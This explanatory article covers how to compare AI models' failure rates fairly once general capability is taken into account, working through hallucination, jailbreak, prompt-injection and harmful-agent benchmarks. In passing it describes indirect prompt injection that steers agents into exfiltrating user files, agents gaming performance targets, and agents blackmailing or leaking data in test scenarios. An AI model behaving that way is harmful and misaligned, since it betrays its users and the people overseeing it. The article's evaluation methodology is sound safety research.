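# Accounting for general capability when comparing how often AI models fail

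## Why a raw failure rate can mislead

A failure rate is the share of test cases in which an AI model does something undesired, such as stating a falsehood or carrying out a harmful request. Developers publish failure rates when they release a model, researchers rank models by them, and buyers and regulators read the rankings as evidence about which models are safe. Most of these tests evaluate large language models, which are programs that learn to write by training on very large amounts of text. Many of these models now also work as agents, carrying out tasks by operating a web browser, a mailbox or a command line.

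One model may fail less often than another because of its safety training, or because of something closer to what people would call its values. But the two models usually also differ in general ability, which itself affects how often a model fails. A published failure rate combines the effects of these causes. Separating them is an old problem in statistics, with some complications specific to AI.

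### Failures with and without pressure

A model that does not know an answer can admit it or make one up. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 difficult factual questions to 36 models and told them that declining was better than answering wrongly. Their hallucination rate looks only at the questions a model did not get right, and gives the share of those on which it answered wrongly:

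hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

Two models, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but Grok 4's hallucination rate was 64% and GPT-5's was 81%. Accuracy can't explain this 17-point gap, which presumably reflects what each model tends to do when it doesn't know the answer. Few comparisons involve models so evenly matched in accuracy. The rate also depends on the denominator, which here is the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly. As a share of all questions, the same wrong answers come to about 39% for Grok 4 and 49% for GPT-5.

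A failure rate depends on the test set, so rates from different test sets are not comparable. A chatbot might fail, for example, by helping a user commit fraud. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes safety tests that put harmful requests of this general kind in conversations modelled on hard cases from real use. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic, because it picked cases that its existing models handled badly.

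The third example is an attack usually called indirect prompt injection. An agent reads a web page for its user, the page contains an instruction to send the user's files to a stranger, and the agent obeys. In OpenAI's tests, resistance to this attack rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra, which means the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that succeed, fell from 3.77% to 0.21%.

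A susceptibility rate is a failure rate measured while someone or something is pushing the model to fail. An attack success rate is one example. The hallucination rate is a plain failure rate, because nobody pushes a model to invent the date of a court case. The failure rate on the fraud request is a plain failure rate if the user simply asks, but a susceptibility rate if the user words the request to get round the model's refusals (a "jailbreak").

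The Astra figures also show why a raw rate is hard to interpret. When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it was the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. OpenAI had also trained it against an automated attacker. The fall from 3.77% to 0.21% is therefore not enough by itself to determine how much greater capability contributed and how much the training against the attacker did.

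### What the scores have in common

General capability is what a model's scores on many different tests of knowledge, reasoning and task completion have in common. The idea is meaningful because those scores have a lot in common.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, computed a rank correlation for each pair of 15 benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks). A rank correlation is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs within a category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. So a model's rank on one benchmark typically predicts its rank on a benchmark from another category almost as well as it predicts its rank on one from the same category.

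Some of this agreement arises because the models were released years apart, and such models fall in the same order on almost any test. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks covering a long stretch of releases show higher correlations for this reason. The order may vary a good deal more from test to test among models released within a few months of each other, such as the current products of rival developers.

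Factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could account for many scores, gives similar results. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used a related method and a different set of tests, put the share at about half. "Claudiness" refers to a second, much weaker dimension, only borderline significant. Models high on it were good at agentic tasks and comparatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest were all versions of Claude, made by Anthropic. This complicates comparisons between developers, because the part of ability that a single number misses may correlate with who made the model.

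### A reversal, worked through

A confounder is something that influences both the factor under comparison and the failure rate, and so creates or hides a difference between models. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025), a test of statistical reasoning, includes a medical example with artificial data, in which a drug looks beneficial across all patients but is harmful within every age group. This can happen when age affects both who takes the drug and who recovers. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

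The remedy is to record each patient's age and compare patients of the same age. Age is then a covariate, a measured variable that the analyst holds equal across the cases being compared. For AI models, the covariate is a capability score, and an adjusted comparison is a comparison of failure rates that accounts for differences in that score.

Suppose two developers each offer five models, and every model takes the same test. The numbers are invented, and size stands in for capability.

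| | Small models | Large models | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 4 models, each failing 30% | 1 model, failing 10% | 26% |
| Developer B | 1 model, failing 35% | 4 models, each failing 12% | 16.6% |

A's average failure rate is (4 × 30 + 1 × 10) / 5 = 26%, and B's is (1 × 35 + 4 × 12) / 5 = 16.6%, so A looks worse by 9.4 points. But A's models fail less often than B's at each size, with rates of 30% against 35% for small models and 10% against 12% for large ones. A's average is higher because small models fail more often, and four of A's five models are small, compared with one of B's five.

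Giving both developers the same product range removes its effect on the comparison. With B's range of one small model and four large ones, A's average failure rate would be (1 × 30 + 4 × 10) / 5 = 14%. That is 12 points below A's actual rate and 2.6 points below B's. The raw gap of 9.4 points is therefore the 12 points that A's mix of sizes adds, minus the 2.6 points by which A outperforms B at equal size.

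The choice of mix changes the size of A's lead here, but not its direction. With A's mix, B would average 30.4% and A would lead by 4.4 points. With equal numbers of small and large models, A would average 20% and B 23.5%, a lead of 3.5 points. All three figures are legitimate, so an adjusted gap means little unless its author states which mix it assumes.

If B's range stays the same, A has a higher raw failure rate than B once more than about a third of A's models are small, which would not be an unusual product range. The reversal happens easily because size changes the failure rate by 20 points or more in this example, while the difference between developers is only 2 to 5 points. If size had mattered less, or the two ranges had been similar, the raw averages would have ranked the developers correctly.

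A size effect of 20 points is also plausible. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) tested attacks on models of different sizes. In its check for grading errors, attacks succeeded about 40% of the time on the small models, excluding Phi-3.5-mini, and about 16% of the time on the large ones. The rate for Phi-3.5-mini was 16.2%, close to the 15.3% for the far larger Llama-3.1-70B.

The models behind those figures also differed in ways other than size. The large models were newer or had better safety training. The researchers ran the small ones on their own machines in a compressed form and reached the large ones through hosted services. An analyst who adjusted for size in such data would also be adjusting for these differences, including some of the safety work that the comparison was supposed to detect.

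### The bias can run either way

General capability lowers some failure rates and raises others, so a reader cannot correct a raw comparison simply by discounting the good results of strong models. A more capable model knows more, so it has fewer gaps to fill with invented facts, and it may be quicker to recognize that an instruction hidden in a web page did not come from its user. But many harmful acts take skill. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) observes that more capable systems have fewer random accidents but could do more harm in malicious hands. A raw comparison therefore makes the stronger model look too good when capability lowers the failure rate, and too bad when capability raises it.

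*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models released in 2024 and 2025 using a capability score that combined results on MMLU and GPQA, two exam-style tests of knowledge. Models with higher scores tended to do better at simulated customer-service tasks (rank correlation +0.60) but behave less safely in fictional scenarios where an agent had the chance to blackmail someone or leak information (rank correlation with safe behaviour −0.44). The exact values deserve little weight because the study covered about 20 models and ran each only once, but the opposite signs are what one would expect if capability can help with both legitimate work and harmful acts.

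Among 18 models tested on AgentHarm, a benchmark that asks agents to carry out harmful tasks of several steps, Llama-3.1-8B had the highest safety score, 0.89 out of 1, and the second-lowest GPQA score. The safety score is one minus the share of a task's grading criteria that the agent met. Refusals are not counted separately, so an agent that attempts a harmful task and fails can score as well as one that refuses. On InjecAgent, which tests whether agents follow instructions planted in what they read, the same Llama model ranked second from the bottom. Either test alone would therefore give a misleading picture of the model's safety.

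Still, weakness alone does not buy a good score. Mistral-Nemo, the one model with a lower GPQA score, got 0.35 on AgentHarm.

Hallucination rates show a similar pattern. On the current leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model, at 79%, but it is not among the three with the lowest hallucination rates. The very small LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest, at 1%. Under the formula, a model that declines nearly every question it cannot answer has a hallucination rate close to zero, however few questions it can answer. Declining those questions is a real strength, but it does not by itself make a model reliable.

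Even within one test, greater capability can make failure more likely in some cases and less likely in others. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests agents under pressure to hit a performance target. In some cases, the larger model found a way to game the target and broke the rules where the smaller one had not. In others, the larger model recognised the ethical or legal problem, refused the shortcut and reported missing the target, while the smaller one carried on. The proposed explanation is that greater capability amplifies whichever consideration already dominates the model's plan. If that is right, no general rule can determine whether to adjust a failure rate up or down for capability, and the analyst has to estimate the direction for each kind of failure.

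Adjusting for general capability sometimes makes little difference. In *PropensityBench* (2025), the correlation between safety and a popular measure of general quality was only about 0.10, so a simple adjustment for that measure would barely change the ranking.

### The order of work

The first step in a comparison is to decide what question it should answer, because an error there affects everything computed afterward. A company choosing a chatbot for its customers wants to know how often that product fails, and the raw rate on a suitable test may be all it needs. Someone asking whether one developer's safety training works better than another's needs to compare failure rates at equal capability. That also requires thinking about whether capability is a confounder or a mediator (a step on the path from cause to effect), and how the models came to be in the sample.

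The next step is to correct the failure rate itself by separating refusals from incompetence and dealing with ambiguous grades. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) examined automated safety tests of small language models and found that ambiguous grades varied systematically with prompt difficulty and model capability. If such grades are left in the data, they can be mistaken for an effect of capability.

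Capability is worth measuring only after that, on tests separate from the safety test and under the same conditions for every model. To keep conditions the same, Wang and colleagues ran MMLU and GPQA themselves instead of using the scores developers report. The adjustment comes next and is usually the shortest part of the work.

The difference in failure rates that remains after accounting for capability scores still needs an explanation. It may come from safety training, from how the researchers ran the models, or from an ability the capability score missed. Only a new experiment can separate some of these possibilities. In the jailbreak study, running the same model both compressed and hosted would have settled whether that difference in setup affected the results, but the researchers did not do this.

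## Deciding what the comparison should hold fixed

A company choosing a chatbot, a researcher testing a safety method and a regulator judging a developer may all start from the same table of failure rates, but they should not all adjust it for capability. Whether each should adjust depends on the change they have in mind, and on whether capability is a cause or a result of that change.

In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) write such questions in a notation from statistics. Y(a) is the outcome if someone set the system to option a, and the effect of choosing a over b is the average of Y(a) − Y(b). Only one of the two outcomes happens in any single case, so the analyst has to infer the other from comparable cases. Deciding what to hold fixed means deciding which cases count as comparable.

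### Which product fails least

For a buyer choosing between a and b, the raw failure rate is the right one to compare. Each product comes with its own capability and whatever safety training its developer gave it, and both affect how often it fails. If the more capable model invents fewer refund rules because it reads the company's documents more accurately, customers benefit just as they would if its developer had trained it to be cautious. An adjusted comparison would estimate how often that model would fail if it were only as capable as its rival, but the buyer can't buy that version.

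A buyer needs to compare models' raw failure rates on the buyer's own kind of work. The comparison should hold fixed the mix of questions and the harness, which is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and limits. Usage logs can mislead because they may not hold the mix of questions fixed. Frauen and colleagues describe a router, a program that sends each query to one of several models. If the router sends harder queries to the larger model, the logs will make that model look worse. Query difficulty confounds the comparison, and adjusting for a capability score does not correct for it.

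Letting users pick their own model causes a similar problem, because the same traits can influence both which model they pick and how they judge its answers. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, prove that each model's value can be recovered by combining a small experiment that randomly overrides users' choices with a simulator that replays the candidate models on stored contexts. With both in place, the logs only make the estimate more precise. So a buyer with a year of logs still has good reason to run a small randomized trial.

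### Whether a safety method works

The cleanest way to measure how a training method affects the failure rate is to train one copy of a model with the method and another without it, then test both. The copies start with the same capability, so no adjustment is needed. Often, however, researchers have only finished models from several developers, some of whom used the method.

Capability may then be a confounder. If developers mostly apply the method to their strongest models, which fail less anyway, part of the raw gap in failure rates would be due to capability. Comparing models that were equally capable before anyone applied the method removes that part.

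But the method may also change capability. Suppose it trains a model to reason through each request before answering. This lowers the failure rate by 5 points directly. It also raises the capability score by 10 points, and each of those points lowers the failure rate by a further 0.4 points:

total effect = 5 + (10 × 0.4) = 9 points

The total effect is everything the method does to the failure rate. The direct effect, 5 points, is what would remain if capability were held constant. The other 4 points come through capability, which makes it a mediator. A researcher who compares trained and untrained models at equal final capability scores will find 5 points, although the total effect for users of the trained model is 9. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, call this overcontrol bias. The adjustment is a mistake if the researcher wants the total effect,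 but it can be correct if they want the direct effect.

Adjusting for a mediator can make an effect look larger, though analysts often assume it can only make it look smaller. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) show this in *Not always towards the null*, using simulated data on education and breast cancer. Higher education raised the risk by 2 percentage points overall, but by 13 points after adjustment for smoking. In the simulation, education reduced smoking and smoking raised the risk, so the adjusted estimate left out the benefit of less smoking.

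The counterpart in AI is safety training that reduces capability. *Safety Instincts* (2025) describes tests in which fine-tuning (further training) on human-written safe answers lowered scores on capability benchmarks, while the paper's proposed method preserved or improved them. Suppose a method directly lowers the failure rate by 5 points but also lowers capability by 5 points, and each lost point of capability raises the failure rate by 0.4 points. The failure rate then falls by 3 points overall, but the adjusted comparison shows a 5-point drop. If the method instead lowers capability by 15 points, the failure rate rises by 1 point overall, yet the adjusted comparison still shows a 5-point drop.

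A lower benchmark score can also be a side effect of training. For example, training might make a model decline some harmless exam questions, lowering its score by 5 points without changing its ability or failure rate. A model without this training that gets the same score is 5 points less able, so its failure rate is 2 points higher. Comparing the two models at equal scores therefore makes the training appear to prevent failures, even though it had no effect on them. Statisticians call the score a collider because both the training and the model's underlying ability affect it. Holding a collider fixed creates a statistical link between its causes.

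The comparison should therefore usually adjust for a capability score measured before applying the method. Later scores are still worth reporting as a second outcome.

A legitimate reason to fix capability at the end of training is that the user needs a model that can do a particular job. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, make this case for fine-tuning, which can weaken a model's safety training even when the new data are harmless. They observe that two widely cited methods for preventing this damage were tested with different training settings, harmful questions and automated judges, so their published results are hard to compare. They propose choosing the training settings by how well the model performs the task the user is fine-tuning it for.

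In their experiments on four small open models, harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes through the training data and less common later, while accuracy on the task mostly kept rising. One method could therefore look worse than another only because one team stopped training early and the other trained to the end. Comparing methods at a fixed performance target shows which one gives the safest model that can do the job, but it does not isolate the part of the safety gain that is unrelated to ability.

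### Whether one developer takes more care

The regulator's question is closer to one about a direct effect. A developer influences its models' failure rates through the care it takes and through how capable it makes them. A regulator may not want to credit a company with care because it could afford more computing power, so it compares models with equal capability scores. The remaining difference between developers is called a developer effect. Capability is a mediator here too, and the regulator adjusts for it deliberately.

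One drawback of holding capability fixed is that some safety work reduces failures by making models more capable. A developer that spends its safety budget teaching models to understand unusual requests may get little credit for it.

Holding capability fixed can also mislead if something unmeasured affects both capability and failures. Suppose developer A has far more computing power than B, and the quality of training data varies from model to model at both companies. A model from B that is as capable as one of A's was probably trained on better data. If better data also lowers the failure rate, B will look more careful than A at equal capability even if it is not. Cinelli and colleagues give a well-known medical example in which babies of smokers die more often than babies of non-smokers, but the order reverses among babies of low birth weight. A plausible reason is that a non-smoker's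 low-weight baby must have some other cause of low weight, such as malnutrition, which may be more dangerous than smoking.

A regulator with two years of data also has to choose between comparing how far each developer's failure rate fell over the year and comparing this year's rates among developers that had the same rate last year. The two methods can give different answers about who did better. The psychologist Frederic Lord illustrated the problem in 1967 with an invented example in which a university weighed its students in September and again in June. One statistician saw that the average weight of each sex had not changed, and concluded that there was no difference to explain. The other compared boys and girls of the same initial weight, and found that the boys had gained more.

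Tennant, Tomova and colleagues (2023) argue in *Lord's 'paradox' explained* that the two statisticians' methods, comparing changes in weight and adjusting for initial weight, can aim at the same quantity, whereas many writers on the paradox conclude that the statisticians answered different questions. In their view, each method is prone to bias, typically in opposite directions. They simulated data in which being a boy added 6.0 kg to final weight at any given initial weight. Comparing the changes gave 0.0 kg. Adjusting for initial weight gave 6.0 kg if the measurements were perfect, 7.8 kg if they contained random error, and 7.0 kg with the average of two such measurements.

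Under their account, the analyst must still choose which effect to estimate. They choose the direct effect because sex already affects weight before September. A regulator that adjusts for last year's failure rate likewise asks only what the developer has done since, and sets aside whatever it did to produce that rate. That may suit a review of recent conduct, but it would be a poor way to judge the developer's whole record.

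Two more difficulties in Lord's example also apply to comparing AI developers. Few of his boys and girls had the same initial weight, so the result depended heavily on the straight lines that the second statistician fitted. If developer A sells only very capable models and developer B only small ones, a comparison at equal capability relies on similar extrapolation. The comparison should generally cover only the range where both have models. Also, if boys and girls ate in separate dining halls, as Tennant and colleagues think likely for the period, nobody could separate the effect of sex from the effect of the food. Differences between developers similarly combine the effects of training data, staff, safety work and product decisions.

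Wang and colleagues found that models from different developers differed in safety even when their MMLU and GPQA scores were similar, but they explicitly declined to draw a causal conclusion. Their capability score may not measure how well a model acts as an agent, and each developer contributed only a few models. A regulator could reasonably ask a developer what it does differently because of such a gap, but the gap would be weak evidence of negligence.

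### Missing models and unfinished runs

Choosing what to include in a comparison also holds something fixed. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017), in *Collider scope*, explain the danger with two coins and a bell that rings whenever either coin lands heads. The coins are independent, but if the bell rings and one coin is tails, the other must be heads, so the coins are linked among the tosses that rang the bell.

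Suppose there are 100 models, half of them highly capable. In each half, 25 models fail often and 25 fail rarely, so capability and failure rate are unrelated. Now suppose an analyst sees only the models on the market.

| Models in the comparison | Highly capable models that fail often | Less capable models that fail often |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 25 of 50 (50%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Without weak models that fail often, because nobody buys them | 25 of 50 (50%) | 0 of 25 (0%) |
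| Without capable models that fail often, because developers hold them back | 0 of 25 (0%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |

The selection alone makes capability seem to cause failures under one rule and prevent them under the other. A buyer choosing among the models on the market can still use the figures, which describe those models correctly. But the figures don't show what would happen if a developer made a model more capable.

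Comparing only frontier models (the most capable of their time) carries this risk if the list depends on both capability and safety, for example because developers release their strongest models only after safety tests. Picking models by capability score alone would not create a link in the example, but it would narrow the range of scores, which can hide a real link. It also usually leaves few models, and with so few, a link can appear by chance. Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between two safety tests across seven models, with a rank correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models.

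Munafò and colleagues also found this distortion in real data. In a large British study of families, mothers' genetic risk of smoking had no detectable relation to whether they held a degree (odds ratio 1.01, where 1 means no link). In a subset of families with DNA samples from several points in time, the odds ratio was 1.20. Non-smokers and women with degrees were both more likely to be in the subset. The distortion is modest, and weak selection caused little bias in the researchers' simulations, so an analyst should ask how strongly capability and failure each affect inclusion before dismissing a result.

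Leaving out unfinished runs has a similar effect within a single test. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests computer-use agents on long tasks, reports safety only for runs with a clear safe or unsafe verdict, excluding those that broke down. Stronger models generally did better on this measure, but we can't tell from these figures alone whether they would still do better if every run counted.

Suppose two models each attempt 50 short tasks and 50 long ones, and both break a rule on 10% of the short tasks and 30% of the long ones. The stronger model finishes every task, so its failure rate is (5 + 15) / 100 = 20%. The weaker model finishes all the short tasks but only 10 of the long ones, so its failure rate among finished tasks is (5 + 3) / 60, or about 13%. It looks safer because it finished fewer of the long tasks, on which both models break the rule more often.

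Wang and colleagues faced this problem on InjecAgent, where the share of usable outputs ranged from 38.7% to 100% depending on the model. They also calculated results with every unusable output counted as safe, and then with every one counted as a successful attack. For the weaker model in the example, the same procedure gives a range from 8% to 48%. This is too wide to rank the two models because the weaker model's finished runs provide so little information.

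### Should safety mean only what capability cannot explain?

Some researchers would build the adjustment into the definition of safety research. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposed that safety researchers should show that their work improves the balance between safety and general capabilities, because work on a goal such as truthfulness can also make models more capable. Ren and colleagues went further and defined AI safety, within machine learning research, as a set of goals that are empirically separable from general capability. In causal terms, they want claims of safety progress to rest on something like the direct effect.

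Their main reason is that if a safety score rises whenever a model gets bigger, a developer can train a bigger model and advertise the result as safety work. They also argue that safety researchers should spend their time on problems that persist as models grow, because the others will shrink anyway.

Ren and colleagues think norms requiring researchers to test safety methods on the same model are too weak. Early research on whether image classifiers could cope with corrupted pictures used measures that controlled for capability, but later work drifted away from them. Ren and colleagues prefer measures with the control built in. For example, the Brier score, a common measure of how good a model's probability estimates are, mixes accuracy with calibration (whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right), while a measure of calibration error alone leaves most of the accuracy out.

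The obvious reply is that a safety gain that comes with capability is still a gain. A patient who gets correct advice from a chatbot benefits just as much if the improvement came from a larger model. Ren and colleagues could accept this, since their definition concerns what safety research should work on, and buyers don't need it. The disagreement matters more when a method lowers failures by raising capability. Under a strict separability rule, that method gets credit only for its direct effect on failures, even if it caused the whole improvement.

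A high correlation also does not show that a safety test measures only capability. Ren and colleagues use as a reference point the correlation of about 0.8 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests. A correlation of that size leaves about a third of the variation unexplained, enough to include a sizeable developer effect. A high correlation could also arise because newer models have had more capability training and more safety training. But Ren and colleagues' results generally changed little when they used base models, which have learned to predict text but have not had post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model follows instructions, reasons and refuses. Improvements in post-training therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

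Separability also changes over time. Ren and colleagues say that ANLI, a language test made of questions people wrote to fool the models of its day, may once have measured something distinct from general performance but now largely tracks it. Under their definition, a research goal can therefore stop counting as safety within a few years. They accept this and recommend that developers keep rechecking the correlations as training methods change.

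A strong argument against relying on capability gains is that the same knowledge that reduces false statements can also help someone build a weapon. The total reduction in false statements is real and benefits users, but a developer that wants to claim its model is safer overall also has to count the other effects.

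## Separating inability from restraint inside the test

A safety test's scoring can let capability distort a comparison even before anyone chooses a capability score. If the test records a failure only when the harm is complete, a model that attempts the harmful act unsuccessfully gets the same mark as a model that declines. Later adjustment cannot fully recover this difference, because the test did not record it.

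### Following an instruction and carrying it out

An agent that reads a planted instruction completes the attack only if it follows the instruction and then manages to finish the job. The attack success rate is therefore a product:

attack success rate = P(follows the instruction) × P(completes it, given that it follows)

Suppose a weak agent follows 60% of planted instructions but completes 20% of those it follows, while a strong agent follows 20% and completes 90%. Their attack success rates are 0.60 × 0.20 = 12% and 0.20 × 0.90 = 18%. The strong agent looks worse, although it follows planted instructions a third as often.

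A company that has to deploy one of the two agents now may still prefer the weak one, since a failed attack usually does less damage than a completed one. But that protection lasts only until the agent becomes more capable. If its developer raised its completion rate to 90% and changed nothing else, its attack success rate would rise from 12% to 54%.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on 97 ordinary tasks involving email, banking, travel and workplace chat, then on 629 combinations of a task with a planted instruction. An attack counted as successful only if the agent met the attacker's goal. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, with a rank correlation of 0.79 between the published success rates for ordinary tasks and for attacks. The researchers did not find this very surprising, because models that do poorly on ordinary tasks often fail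 to carry out the attacker's goal even when they try to follow the planted instruction.

The table shows six of the ten models. The last column gives the attack success rate divided by the share of ordinary tasks completed. If attackers' tasks are about as hard as users' tasks, this ratio estimates how often each model followed the planted instruction.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success rate | Implied rate of following |
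|---|---|---|---|
| Command-R+ | 25.4% | 0.95% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.9% | 8.4% | 25% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.5% | 20.0% | 58% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 11.3% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 47.7% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 33.9% | 43% |

The last column runs from 4% to 69%, whereas it would be roughly flat if inability explained everything. Claude 3 Opus completed nearly as many ordinary tasks as GPT-4o, but attacks on it succeeded about a quarter as often, so something other than inability must have protected it. The division is crude because the attackers' tasks took from one to twenty steps and may have been easier or harder than the users' tasks. AgentDojo also does not record whether an agent started on the planted instruction, so the proposed explanation went untested. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and much larger studies have since examined whether capable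 models are still easier to attack.

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) recorded separately whether a planted instruction diverted a web agent from its user's task and whether the attacker's goal was achieved by the end. A language model judged the first, and a fixed rule checked the second. The tests ran on working copies of GitLab, a site for software projects, and of a Reddit-like forum. Depending on the agent and its setup, planted instructions diverted the agent in 17% to 86% of the 84 cases, but the attacker's goal was achieved in only 0% to 17%. The researchers call this "security through incompetence".

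| Agent and setup | Diverted | Attack completed | Completed, given diverted | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with a warning in its instructions | 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, trained to rank web content below its user's instructions | 53.6% | 0% | 0% | 29.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, with a warning | 50.0% | 3.6% | 7% | 71.4% |
| o1, first setup | 85.7% | 16.7% | 19% | 70.2% |
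| o1, second setup | 58.3% | 15.5% | 27% | 66.7% |

Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o-mini completed any attacks. For GPT-4o, this was partly because it stayed on task in five cases out of six. GPT-4o-mini was diverted in more than half the cases, and it also failed most of its users' tasks, which the researchers had chosen to be easy. The two o1 setups differ only in which part of the prompt held the description of the agent's tools. That change cut diversions by 27 points but reduced completed attacks only from 14 to 13, so a test that scored only completed attacks would have missed the effect. The completion rates in the fourth column are based on very few successes (three for Claude), so each rate deserves little weight on its own.

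The second factor in the formula also reflects more than ability. Evtimov and colleagues reviewed GPT-4o's actions by hand in one setup and found that its first step served the attacker in nearly half the cases. It then sometimes returned to the user's task, and often became confused and clicked on something irrelevant. Returning to the user's task looks more like restraint than inability, but it lowers the completion rate just as confusion does.

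### Harmful tasks that the agent fails to finish

The same problem arises when the user asks for harm. Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) had a good reason to base the harm score in *AgentHarm* on how much of the task an agent completes, and not only on whether it refuses. Some jailbreaks make a model compliant but incoherent, and a test that counted only refusals would overrate those attacks. The harm score therefore suits researchers who want to know how much harm an attack can get out of an agent.

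It is much less suited to comparing restraint. The researchers found that GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than GPT-4o on these tasks because it more often made up tool inputs, recovered less well from errors, and sometimes made one call where the task needed several. Each of these mistakes makes GPT-3.5 Turbo look safer.

AgentHarm also makes it possible to separate inability from restraint. A second judge looks for a refusal anywhere in the run, and the researchers report the average score on tasks the agent did not refuse. Under a simple jailbreak, GPT-4o refused 13.6% of tasks and scored 84.2% on the others. Multiplying the share of tasks it did not refuse by that score gives 0.864 × 84.2% = 72.7%, which matches the published harm score.

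Without a jailbreak, GPT-4o mini had a harm score of 62.5% and a refusal rate of 22%, while Mistral Large 2 had a harm score of 82.2% and a refusal rate of 1.1%. If refused tasks scored nothing, the two models averaged about 80% and 83% on the tasks they attempted, so most of the 20-point gap comes from refusals rather than skill. This estimate is approximate because an agent can earn partial credit before it refuses.

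Refusal rates can also miss restraint. GPT-4o sometimes accepted a harmful task and then did something milder, such as writing a post that discouraged self-harm when the user had asked for one encouraging it. The refusal judge may not classify such a run as a refusal, and the harm score counts it as a failed attempt. An analyst who attributes every failure without a refusal to inability will therefore understate GPT-4o's restraint.

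Later work with the same benchmark has made more use of the separate measures. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) treats the refusal signal as a complement to the harm score. *AgentAlign* (2025) reports the refusal rate and the score on unrefused tasks for 176 harmful requests and for their 176 harmless counterparts. Readers can tell from the harmless results whether a safety method works by making the agent useless.

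### Invented answers

False statements have the same two-part structure. A model invents an answer when it does not know the right one and does not say so.

| | Model K | Model L |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 | 50 |
| Invented | 16 | 20 |
| Declined | 4 | 30 |
| Invented, as a share of all questions | 16% | 20% |
| Invented, as a share of questions answered | 17% | 29% |
| Invented, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 80% | 40% |

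K gives fewer false answers overall, which is what its users will notice. But when K doesn't have the right answer, it gives a false one twice as often as L does. In the earlier formula, K's raw rate is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16 and L's is 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20.

The error rate among answered questions still favours K and does not fully adjust for ability. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) reports this rate together with coverage, the share of questions the model answers, and multiplies the two to get the raw error rate. For K that is 96% × 16.7% = 16%. Both error rates fall when a model learns more facts, even if it remains just as ready to guess.

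*KGHaluBench* (2026) includes two models with equal knowledge but different hallucination rates. On questions about particular people, places and things, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each matched the reference description 38.8% of the time. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of all questions and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined to answer far more often. Among the questions each model did not get right, the rates were 49% for Llama and 96% for Gemma.

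The conditional rate can also stay the same while knowledge grows. The Decoder, a news site, reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had more factual knowledge than Gemini 2.5 Pro but the same 88% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. The raw rate would have fallen, and a reader might have attributed the drop to greater caution.

Dividing by the number of questions each model missed still doesn't make the comparison fair, because the models missed different questions. K's 20 misses are probably among the hardest questions in the test. L may have missed the same 20 plus 30 easier ones. Suppose L invented answers to 16 of the hard questions and 4 of the easier ones. That gives L's 20 inventions in 50 misses, but on the hard questions L invented answers at the same 80% rate as K. The whole gap between 80% and 40% would then come from the easier questions, which didn't test K's tendency to invent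 because K answered them correctly. Comparing the models only on questions that both missed removes this problem but leaves a smaller sample.

Results also depend on how a test detects admissions of ignorance. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), which tests the memory of healthcare agents, also computes hallucinations as a share of incorrect responses. It identifies refusals by matching common phrases, so a model that expresses doubt in unusual words will be counted as having made something up.

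A model can have a low conditional rate simply because it declines often, whatever the question. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested for this with two versions of multiple-choice questions, one containing the correct answer and one with a wrong option in its place. When the correct answer was present, the share of questions declined ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra among the eight models tested. Removing the correct answer raised the estimated rate of declining for every model, but the increases were modest compared with that range, and the evidence of a change was statistically firm for only two models. So the models differed mostly in how readily they declined at all, and much less in how well they noticed that no option was right. Declining when the correct answer is present isn't always a mistake, since the model may not know it, but it leaves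 the user without an answer.

Some capability scores also include hallucination measures. The Intelligence Index v5 from Artificial Analysis (2026) weights accuracy on AA-Omniscience at 10% and avoiding hallucination on the same questions at 5%. Adjusting a hallucination rate for this index would therefore partly adjust the rate for itself.

### Lies and mistaken beliefs

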